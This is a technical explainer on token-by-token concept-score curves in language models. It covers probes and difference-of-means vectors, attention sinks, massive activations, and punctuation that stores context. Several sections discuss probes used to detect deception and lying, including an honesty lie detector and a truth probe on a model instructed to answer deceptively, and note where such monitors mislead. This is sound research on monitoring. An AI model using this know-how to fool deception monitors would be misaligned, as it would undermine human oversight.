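# Concept-score curves across a language model's generation: what spikes and drift can and cannot show

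## How a score curve is computed and what a causal reading claims

A concept-score curve plots how strongly a language model's internal activity matches a chosen concept, such as desperation, deception or refusal, at each successive piece of a text. Researchers draw these curves to catch things that the finished text may not show, such as dishonesty behind a plausible answer. Published curves usually show a pattern, such as a spike, a fall or a slow drift, along with an explanation for it. But the calculation gives a score at every point of every text, and a spike that changed what the model went on to write can look exactly like one that reflected a word already in the text.

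### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector at each of its layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds its result to the vector, so *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the vector at any depth as a running sum of all the contributions so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and they call its value at one token and one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

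Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes out this constraint formally. Because later text cannot change an earlier score, a researcher can recover the whole curve by running a finished answer through the model once. The activation at a token already has that token as an input, and the model uses it to predict the next one. If a deception score peaks on the word "lie", the peak may influence everything after it, but it cannot have produced "lie" itself, because the model chose that word one position earlier.

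### Building a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in the residual stream that separates text with a concept from text without it. The simplest way to compute one, called the difference of means, is to record activations at one layer for both groups of texts, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

v = μ₁ − μ₀

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computed a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B this way. The study averaged the activations over all tokens of each response, and a second model rated every response for altruism from 0 to 100. The study kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50, then averaged the differences between their activations. The vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) come from the same kind of contrast.

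The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict whether the concept is present. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation, w and b are the learned weights and offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier's verdict switches at 0.5. The weight vector w is itself a direction, so it can serve as a concept vector too, but it generally differs from the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the relation exactly for a close relative of the logistic probe, the Fisher discriminant:

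w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the within-group covariance, which measures how widely examples in the same group scatter. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples scatter widely and more to those in which they vary little, even if the gap between the groups is small there. In practice there are fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse, and Sadeghi and Becker use (Σ + λI)⁻¹ instead, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the resulting direction approaches that of the plain difference of means.

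Both recipes typically learn from one activation per text, either the average over the response's tokens or the activation at its last token. A score curve is then computed by applying the result to every token separately, even though the training doesn't determine what score an individual token, such as a comma, should get.

### Six tokens worked through

This example uses the sentence "We have no time left.", split into six tokens, and activations of two numbers instead of several thousand. If the mean activation is (4, 5) for texts with desperation and (1, 1) for texts without it, the concept vector is the difference, v = (3, 4), with length ‖v‖ = 5.

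The basic score is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. For "time", with activation (3, 4), it is 3×3 + 4×4 = 25. Dividing by the length of v gives the projection, 5. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the activation as well, which leaves only the angle between the two vectors, on a scale from −1 to 1:

projection = h · v / ‖v‖  
cosine = h · v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

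| Token | Activation | Its length | Projection | Cosine | Centred projection | z-score | Mean of last 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | −3.9 | −1.30 | – |
| have | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | −3.9 | −1.30 | – |
| no | (0, 5) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| time | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.87 | 3.00 |
| left | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.9 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
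| . | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 1.30 | 4.67 |

The projection curve runs 0, 0, 4, 5, 3, 6 and peaks on the full stop, while the cosine curve peaks on "time". The full stop's activation has the same direction as the activation of "left" but is twice as long, so it peaks in the projection only because of its length. Real models have much more extreme differences in length at attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first) that receive much attention regardless of their content.

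Centring means subtracting a reference activation m from h before scoring. With m at the midpoint of the two group means, (2.5, 3), every projection drops by 3.9. The curve keeps its shape, but zero is now halfway between the groups, and "left" falls on the side of the group without desperation. Centring changes a cosine curve more because it moves the point from which the angle is measured. The cosine for "no" falls from 0.80 to 0.03, while the cosine for "time" stays at 0.98.

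A z-score expresses each score as a distance from the average in standard deviations:

zₜ = (sₜ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The six projections have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.31. When both figures come from the plotted text, as here, z-scoring makes small variations in a nearly flat curve look large. Computing them from a large body of neutral text avoids this.

A rolling mean replaces each score with the average over a window of k tokens:

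rₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / k

Smoothing with k = 3 removes the dip at "left", so the score seems to rise steadily through the sentence. A window centred on each token would also mix in later tokens, so the curve could start to rise before the word that causes the rise. Smoothing changes the signal as well as the noise, so it is safer to keep it out of the analysis. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) interpolates between token scores only to draw a smooth path and takes all its measurements from the original points.

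Pooling turns the scores of a whole text into one number. Here, mean pooling gives 3 and maximum pooling gives 6, which is again the full stop's score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares mean pooling with last-token pooling and with a weighting that the probe learns. Pooling can also produce a curve. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) passes each activation through a small network, takes each coordinate's maximum over all tokens so far, and scores the result. These maximums can never fall, so a plateau in the curve does not show that the concept is still active.

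### The honesty scans of 2023

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, is an early example of token-by-token scoring. They had a model process true statements while instructed to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, took the differences between paired activations, and kept the direction along which those differences varied most. The resulting honesty vector distinguished the two instructions on new examples more than 90% of the time. They then scored each layer at each of the first 40 tokens of two answers from Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model. In one answer the model admitted copying a friend's homework, and in the other it said it would tell the police that a killing was self-defence. The self-defence answer showed far more of the activity associated with dishonesty.

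Zou and colleagues built a lie detector that sums the negated honesty scores of the middle 20 layers at each token. It responded to lies the model told under pressure, but also to text that contained no lie. In one scenario, a student has destroyed the gradebook after getting a D−. The model reports the true grade but remarks that it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better", and the detector flagged that phrase. An immorality score of the same type rose on the words "use the gun" in a harmless output. Zou and colleagues took the flagged phrase as a sign that the detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies, and they conceded that the immorality score may not reliably track intent. We would also expect both results if the scores followed vocabulary.

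### A curve that follows its text

The same sensitivity to text is useful for locating a concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for ambition on last-token activations from a dataset of 11,854 short examples. To test it, they had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appears only in the two sentences that join the three paragraphs. They ran Llama-3-8B over the stories, read the probe at layer 13 after every word, averaged the outputs across stories by word position and applied a 10-word moving average. The curve rises above 0.5 in the two ambitious sentences and falls below it elsewhere.

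Scoring the mean of all activations up to each word made the pattern vanish. The second ambitious sentence is the 22nd of the story, so it has little effect on an average that includes the 21 before it.

The curves look neat partly because Abdelwahab and colleagues picked the layer that tracked these same stories best, layer 13. The best layers for other concepts in the same model were quite different (31 for investigation, 7 for democracy). Still, they hadn't trained the probe on the stories, and the other six models they tested showed similar trends.

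The larger limit is that the plot cannot show cause. Llama-3-8B did not write the stories, so no peak can have influenced the words in them. Vocabulary alone may also be enough to detect ambition in many cases. On the short examples, a probe on averaged layer-0 activations, which carry no context, detected it with 87% accuracy. The ambition curve is good evidence that a probe can follow a concept through a long text, but the study leaves to later work whether the activation affects what the model would write next.

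### Three readings of a peak

Suppose a desperation curve spikes partway through a model's answer. The spike may be text-driven, meaning that the words present are enough to predict it. For example, the score may rise because the answer mentions a deadline. The spike may also come from the way the model processes that type of token. If the activations at full stops or line breaks lie partly along the concept vector, the score will spike there even in unrelated text, such as a cake recipe. Or the spike may mark a causal event, which is a change in activations at particular tokens that, if altered, would change the model's later output.

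A score can be both text-driven, meaning that the text produced it, and causal, meaning that the activation it measures affects what the model writes next. For example, a model that reads a threat and writes a panicked reply may well do so through the activation that the threat produced. Showing that the words predict the curve therefore does not refute a causal claim. But the curve is not evidence for one, since it would look the same whether or not the activation affected the reply.

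To check directly whether the text drives a concept score, one can insert the suspected words into a neutral passage, or paraphrase them away in the original, and recompute the score. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used insertion to test SAE features, which are directions that a network called a sparse autoencoder learns without labels and that researchers interpret from the texts that activate them. The study took features that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted three of each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. It classed a feature as token-driven if its activation rose by a large margin (an effect size of at least 0.8).

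If the score peaks at the same punctuation mark in unrelated documents, or peaks just as high there when the researcher uses a random vector instead of the concept's direction, that is evidence that the peak comes from the token type and has little to do with the concept.

### Steering, patching and what they would show

Only an intervention can establish a causal event. The most common one is steering, which adds the concept vector to the activations during generation:

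h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. When Anthropic steered models with the evil vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. Zou and colleagues added their honesty vector to make a model tell the truth and subtracted it to make the model lie. Such results show that the direction can change behaviour, but not that a particular peak did so in an ordinary run, because steering usually acts on many tokens and may be stronger than anything that occurs naturally.

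Activation patching is more local. The researcher replaces the activation at one token and layer with the activation from another run, for example one in which the prompt gives no cause for desperation, and measures how the output changes. If the output changes, and equally large swaps at neighbouring tokens don't change it, that is good evidence of a causal event. But a whole activation contains much besides the concept, so a narrower edit removes only the component along v. In the worked example, removing the projection of 4 from the activation at "no" changes it from (0, 5) to (−2.4, 1.8) and leaves the component perpendicular to v unchanged.

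A causal test also depends on the choice of vector, because the vector that detects a concept best may not steer the model best. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately, but steering with its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found the same split in three models under tighter control, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. They tested directions between the discriminant and the difference of means for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. A curve from the most accurate probe may therefore track something the model makes little use of. *Representation Without Control*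 (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal, meaning that they can be read from the activations but have no causal connection to the output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this within a single probe. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke a truth probe's direction down into SAE features. The model's answer was also sensitive to some of the features that the probe weighted heavily. Removing 16 to 54 of these shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score more (a relative shift of 0.24) than removing the shared ones did (0.05). A score can therefore move a good deal while most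 answers stay the same. The gap in flipped answers was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with 12.2% flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

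## Peaks at the first token, full stops and line breaks

In the six-token example, doubling the length of the full stop's activation was enough to make it the peak. In real models, a few tokens have activations around a hundred times as long as their neighbours'. The first token of a text is almost always one of them, and in some models full stops, line breaks and a few short words are too. A score computed at such a token can dwarf the rest of the curve, whatever the concept.

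### Attention sinks and massive activations

Each layer of a language model has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. At every token, a head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the effect while looking for a way to run models on endless text with limited memory. A model can save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens available to attention, but this works only until the first few tokens drop out. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) then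 rises by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four initial tokens brings it back down. The heads had been putting much of their weight on those tokens, even though their content was irrelevant. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to softmax, because the weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is useful to a head. They also trained two small models, one with a dedicated sink token in every training text. Keeping the sink token alone was enough for stable predictions in that model, while the other required several initial tokens.

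In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues (2024) then found very large values at the same tokens. They define a massive activation as a single coordinate of a token's activation whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

| Model | Largest value | Median value | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or line break |
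| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

In each of these models, the massive activations always appear in the same two coordinates (numbers 1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B). In Llama-2-7B they arise in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, so choosing a different middle layer for the concept vector does not avoid them.

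### How the first token becomes a spike token

Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out where the large values come from. They call a token with massive activations a spike token. The first token has nothing before it, so every head must give it a weight of 1. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention therefore never updates it with information from any other token. All the attention block can do is apply a fixed matrix to the token's own normalised activation:

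attention output = W h₁

W combines the learned weights of all the heads and is the same for every text. In the early layers, this fixed transformation moves the activation of almost any first token towards one particular direction, s. A feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along s. In Llama-2-7B this happens in the second layer, and the block's output in coordinate k is roughly

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

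Here h is the normalised input to the block. The constant λₖ is very large for the few coordinates that spike. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output, because the alignment is squared. The spiking coordinates share almost the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

In these coordinates, later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so the spike persists until one of the last blocks adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

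Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested whether position matters rather than meaning by putting every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens became spike tokens there, and most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Tokens that spiked at the start rarely did so at later positions.

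How the amplification works is less settled. The formula assumes that a gating function inside the feed-forward block passes its input on almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found this approximately true only of Llama-2-7B. They instead trace the spike to a single coordinate of the block's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In a sequence of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When they fed the block random vectors, a large value in coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but a large value in either of two other coordinates did not.

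They also overwrote the coordinate at the first token of ten natural sentences. Values of −7.5 or lower reduced that token's share of the next layer's attention from 89% to 46%, but values of −2.5 or higher, including zero, left it at 89%. A high value in the coordinate can evidently trigger a spike, but the sink doesn't seem to require a high value.

### How full stops and line breaks follow

Full stops and line breaks have earlier tokens to attend to, so they reach the same result differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trace the start of this process to normalisation. Before each block, the model rescales a token's activation to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The initial vectors of full stops and line breaks point in almost the same direction as the list of learned factors, so the multiplication leaves them unusually long. Many heads in the early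 layers then put most of their attention weight on the token itself, whatever came before it. This makes a full stop nearly equivalent to a first token, which can attend only to itself. The attention block applies an almost fixed transformation, which moves the activation towards s, and the feed-forward block amplifies it.

There is less evidence for this route than for the first token, because the vocabulary test covered only the first position. The pattern also differs between models. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. In Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they found them at delimiters and at words such as "and", "from" and "of", as well as at the first token. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break of a text has them, but later ones don't. If full stops attended to themselves regardless of context,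 we would expect the later ones to spike too, so the explanation is probably incomplete for that model.

In the pretrained models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues examined, the spike also makes the token an attention sink. After normalisation, the few huge coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length and the rest of the token's content shrinks almost to nothing, so different spike tokens become nearly identical, with cosine similarities close to 1 in Llama-2-7B. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector computed from each available token. Since spike tokens always produce nearly the same key, a head can learn queries that match it by default.

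### What sinks do for the model

Trained models depend on these values. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37% and the model could no longer predict text. Zeroing the same number of typical coordinates did no harm, and neither did replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts. The values therefore have to be large but don't have to vary with the text. This makes zeroing the whole activation at a sink peak a misleading causal test. It would probably wreck the output whatever concept the researcher had plotted, so the damage would not be evidence about desperation or deception.

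Sinks most likely exist to let heads switch off. When the context contains nothing useful to a head, the head can put its attention weight on the sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard design, 46% of heads had a sink and the largest activation reached 3,818. When they gave each head a gate that could scale down its output depending on the current activation, only 6.4% of heads had a sink, the largest activation fell to 186, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. With a gate that did not depend on the text, 41% of heads still had a sink.

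Sinks may also slow the mixing of information between tokens, which would otherwise become excessive in deep models, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025).

A less common view is that the model stores information in sinks and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work reporting that, in models that process both images and text, the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. If that is also true of text-only models, some of the variation in a sink's score could be meaningful, even though the score's height mostly isn't.

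A sink doesn't have to produce a spike. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation at the end of each block, the largest activation dropped to 520, while 45% of heads kept a sink. But extra normalisation doesn't always keep values moderate. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the normalisation at the end of layers in Google's Gemma-3 produced activations too large for a common 16-bit number format, whose maximum is about 65,500. Researchers therefore have to measure activation lengths in the model they are studying.

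### What a spike does to a score curve

Suppose an ordinary token has an activation of length 50 and a cosine of 0.3 with the concept vector. Its projection is 50 × 0.3 = 15. A sink token with an activation of length 5,000 and a cosine of only 0.02 has a projection of 100.

A cosine of 0.02 can arise without any connection to the concept. A vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has entries of typical size 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. If the spike is in one coordinate, a random direction will give the sink a score of around 5,000/64 ≈ 78, positive or negative, so the sink can appear as a deep trough as easily as a peak. Its score will also be similar in unrelated texts, because the massive activations barely change from one text to another.

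The next table compares the ordinary token with two sinks. Each sink has a spike of 5,000 in a single coordinate, where the concept vector has an entry of 0.02. Apart from the spike, one sink contains none of the concept, and the other contains as much of it as the ordinary token does.

| Token | Projection | Cosine | Projection without the spike coordinate | Cosine without the spike coordinate |
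|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 15 | 0.300 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Sink without the concept | 100 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sink with the concept | 115 | 0.023 | 15 | 0.30 |

Cosine similarity correctly ranks the ordinary token above the empty sink. But it scores the other sink at 0.023, almost as low as the empty one. That sink's real component of 15 adds just 0.003 to the cosine, because cosine similarity divides by the vector's length and the spike makes up nearly all of that length.

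This low cosine partly reflects what the next block receives, because that block also normalises the activation and so gets the concept component at about a hundredth of its usual strength. But the residual stream still contains the component at full size, and the last layers may be able to use it once the spike has gone.

Z-scores allow a single sink to flatten everything else. Take 200 tokens whose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, including one real peak of 3. If one of the other tokens is a sink and scores 100, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to

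√((199 + 100²) / 200 − 0.5²) ≈ 7.1

The real peak now has a z-score of (3 − 0.5) / 7.1 ≈ 0.35, too small to notice in a plot. With a sink score of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 70 and the real peak would fall slightly below average. The sink's z-score would hardly change, from 14.0 to 14.1, because no value among 200 can lie more than √199 standard deviations from the mean. A z-scored curve therefore gives little idea of how extreme the sink was.

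Pooling and smoothing do not remove the sink's effect. The maximum over the text is the sink's score, and a rolling mean over 20 tokens turns a score of 100 at the sink into a plateau of about 5 that lasts 20 tokens.

A curve that covers only the model's answer is less likely to include the first-token spike, because the prompt comes before the answer. But the spike appears if the researcher runs the answer through the model without the prompt. In models such as Mixtral-8x7B, delimiters inside the answer can also spike, though in long texts mostly near the beginning.

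### When the spike gets into the concept vector

Averaging over all the tokens of a text can carry the spike into the concept vector. In Llama-2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557. At the first token, an activation of that size adds about 25.6 to its coordinate's average over a 100-token text and about 12.8 over a 200-token text. If the desperate texts in a dataset had 100 tokens and the neutral ones 200, the difference of means would contain about 12.8 in that coordinate, where a typical activation is around 0.2. The "desperation" vector would then largely reflect the spike. With texts of equal length, the spikes mostly cancel. Using only the last token avoids the first-token spike, but in some models the last token may be a full stop with a spike of its own.

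Direct measurements of this contamination are scarce. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) comes closest. Hollowell applied Anthropic's method for computing emotion vectors to Google's Gemma 2 27B, ran the resulting 171 vectors over 47,274 documents, and recorded where each one peaked. At least 52% peaked on tokens that Hollowell classes as structurally non-conceptual. Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell got these results despite leaving the first 49 tokens of each story out of the averages and removing directions that were prominent in neutral text.

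The 52% figure means that the highest point of a curve is a poor guide to what a vector represents. It does not measure contamination by massive activations, because Hollowell does not trace the peaks to them and some punctuation carries real information about the preceding sentence.

Line breaks can also affect a probe by changing how text is split into tokens. During the project behind *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of probes for refusal and for a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, a file conversion left Windows-style line endings in the prompts. This changed how the model's tokeniser split them, which alone reversed the sign of a main result. The study leaves out the start-of-text marker and whitespace-only tokens before averaging.

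### Remedies and their costs

Plotting the length of each activation underneath the score curve is a useful first step because it makes spike tokens easy to spot. How to handle them depends on where they occur.

Dropping the first token loses almost no information. In many models it is a special marker that precedes the text, and the model has processed nothing else at that point. Dropping more tokens as a precaution soon discards too much, since the first 50 tokens make up a quarter of a 200-token answer. Neither approach removes spikes at later full stops.

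Masking all delimiters removes the peaks at full stops and line breaks, but it also discards any information about the preceding text that the model has stored there. It also misses some spikes, because in some models "and" and "of" spike too. A better rule is to mask tokens by their measured activations, for example with the threshold that Mingjie Sun and colleagues used, so that ordinary full stops stay in the curve.

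Normalising every activation to length 1, as cosine similarity does, seems to lose little information at ordinary tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes on normalised activations were about as accurate as probes on the originals, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. But these probes classified whole examples, so the result doesn't show whether the cosine is informative at a sink. Aparin and Gaintseva did find that activation lengths at the first token have a distinct distribution in the Llama and Qwen models. Normalising also fails if the concept vector itself has a large entry in the spike coordinate. A unit-length concept vector with an entry of 0.5 there would have a cosine of about 0.5 with every sink.

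Removing the spike coordinates from both the activation and the concept vector solves that problem and recovers the hidden component in the table above. The researcher must remove them only in the copy used for scoring, because zeroing them inside the model would break it. The score then loses whatever those coordinates contribute at ordinary tokens, which is probably little when there are two of them among 4,096. The coordinates differ between models, so the researcher has to find them for each one. Smaller outliers can remain. In Llama-2-13B, the largest value after the two massive ones is 51, more than 100 times the median.

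Subtracting the average score of each token type, measured on neutral text, keeps every token in the curve. It works best if all tokens of a type behave alike, and in Llama-2-7B they don't. If the first of 20 full stops in a text scores 100 and the rest score 0, their average is 5. Subtracting it leaves the first at 95 and pushes the others down to −5. Averaging by position as well as type would help, but it needs much more neutral text. The subtraction also removes any information about the concept that full stops carry in general and keeps only the differences between them.

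Some of the spike remains even at the first token, where the average fits well. The largest massive activation in Llama-2-7B varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141. For a random direction, this variation alone moves the score by about 141/64 = 2.2, while an ordinary token would typically score below 1. In Llama-2-13B, the standard deviation is only 14.6, which moves the score by about 0.2.

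If the only concern is the scale of the plot, a researcher can leave the sink in and replace the mean and standard deviation with measures that one outlier doesn't distort. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) similarly sets the strength of the vectors it adds to a model's activations relative to the median length of those activations. For a z-score, the researcher would subtract the median and divide by the typical distance from it, scaled to match a standard deviation. In the 200-token example, the real peak then stays at about 3, while the sink is at about 100 and easy to identify.

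## Punctuation and role markers that carry information about the text

Masking all punctuation discards some real readings, because in several models commas, full stops and line breaks hold information about the preceding text that the model uses later. Role markers, the fixed tokens that show whose turn it is in a conversation, may also hold such information.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

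The first detailed evidence was about sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in small open models and traced which tokens the models took sentiment from. One task was to complete reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads at the end of the review attended to "incredible" and "enjoyed". They also took sentiment from the second "movie", a neutral word, because other heads had already copied it there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation.

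Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on a harder task. In each story, one person loves parties and another hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". They measured the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous", which are the scores the model gives each word as the next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The attention heads that mattered for this difference attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties".

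To measure how much information passed through the commas, they patched in activations from a version of the story with the preferences reversed. They patched only the value vectors, which hold what a head passes on from a token, and froze the attention weights so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Patching only the commas cut the logit difference by 37%, patching only the words before them cut it by 38%, and patching both cut it by 75%. The commas therefore contributed about as much as the phrases they followed.

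The effect of patching the full stop, relative to patching the phrase before it, grew with distance. When the story continued directly after "John loves parties.", patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. The ratio was 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens in between and 1.15 with 22. If that trend continues, punctuation may be among the most informative tokens in a long transcript, but Tigges and colleagues tested no longer gaps and call the result a first step.

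Another test used real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for 18 of the 38 lost points. Their share was smaller when measured by the logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed from the commas alone. Replacing each comma's whole activation with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only slightly more than removing the sentiment direction, so sentiment was probably most of what the commas contributed to this task.

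### Punctuation as context memory

Later work looked for more general information. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined the activations of a single token across all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Their measure is

C = −log P(preceding text | the token's activations)

so a low C means that the token holds a lot of information about its context. On Wikipedia passages, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest values in the OPT, Phi and Llama models. Nouns had among the highest.

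Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such words and marks from the text of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose. The table shows the percent accuracy of two of the four models they tested.

| Text given to the model | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, BABILong | Mistral-7B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, BABILong |
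|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| Without punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 32.2 |
| Without articles | 41.5 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 36.8 |
| Without stop words ("the", "and", "in") | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 32.4 |

These drops in accuracy are consistent with punctuation serving as memory, but they are weak evidence for it. Deleting a comma from the input also removes a grammatical boundary and leaves text unlike normal training data. Accuracy fell even when GPT-4o deleted only what it classified as irrelevant to the meaning, but that text is still unusual. Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstructing the context, yet Llama-3-8B did just as well on BABILong without articles, which is another reason for caution.

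In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed the models' activations rather than the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on small logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then they set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the activations at punctuation were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

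These counts probably overstate the role of summaries. The question mark is the last token of the example problem, where a language model normally produces its answer, so we would expect it to matter in late layers even if it held no summary. Some of the damage may also come from zeroing attention sinks.

Another of their experiments avoids both difficulties. They replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different problem, then asked the model about the fact in that other problem. If the activation at the full stop holds a summary of its sentence, the model should answer as if it had read the other fact. DeepSeek did so about 60% of the time when they swapped at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap made little difference to Gemma. By layer 4, swapping the words of the first sentence had lost much of its effect in GPT-2 and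 DeepSeek, as we would expect if the information had moved from the words to the full stop.

### The colon after "Assistant"

In conversations with Claude, the word "Assistant" and a colon come just before each reply. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured emotion scores at this colon in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using vectors extracted from stories about characters with particular emotions.

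One experiment used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure that they are nothing to worry about. The model wrote 20 tokens in reply to each prompt, and the emotion scores were averaged over those tokens. Scores at the colon before the reply correlated with these averages at r = 0.87 (about 76% of the variance), compared with r = 0.59 (about 35%) for scores at the user's final punctuation. The scores at the two positions correlated with each other at only r = 0.11, so those at the colon did not just reflect the user's emotion. For example, the "loving" score was considerably higher at the colon than at the user's punctuation for all eight prompts.

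The colon's scores also depend on the meaning of the earlier text. In one pair of prompts, a user who feels great reports having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for more. The prompts differ by only one digit, but in late layers the "terrified" score at the colon was clearly higher for the dangerous dose. If the peak came only from how the model processes colons, it would be the same for both prompts.

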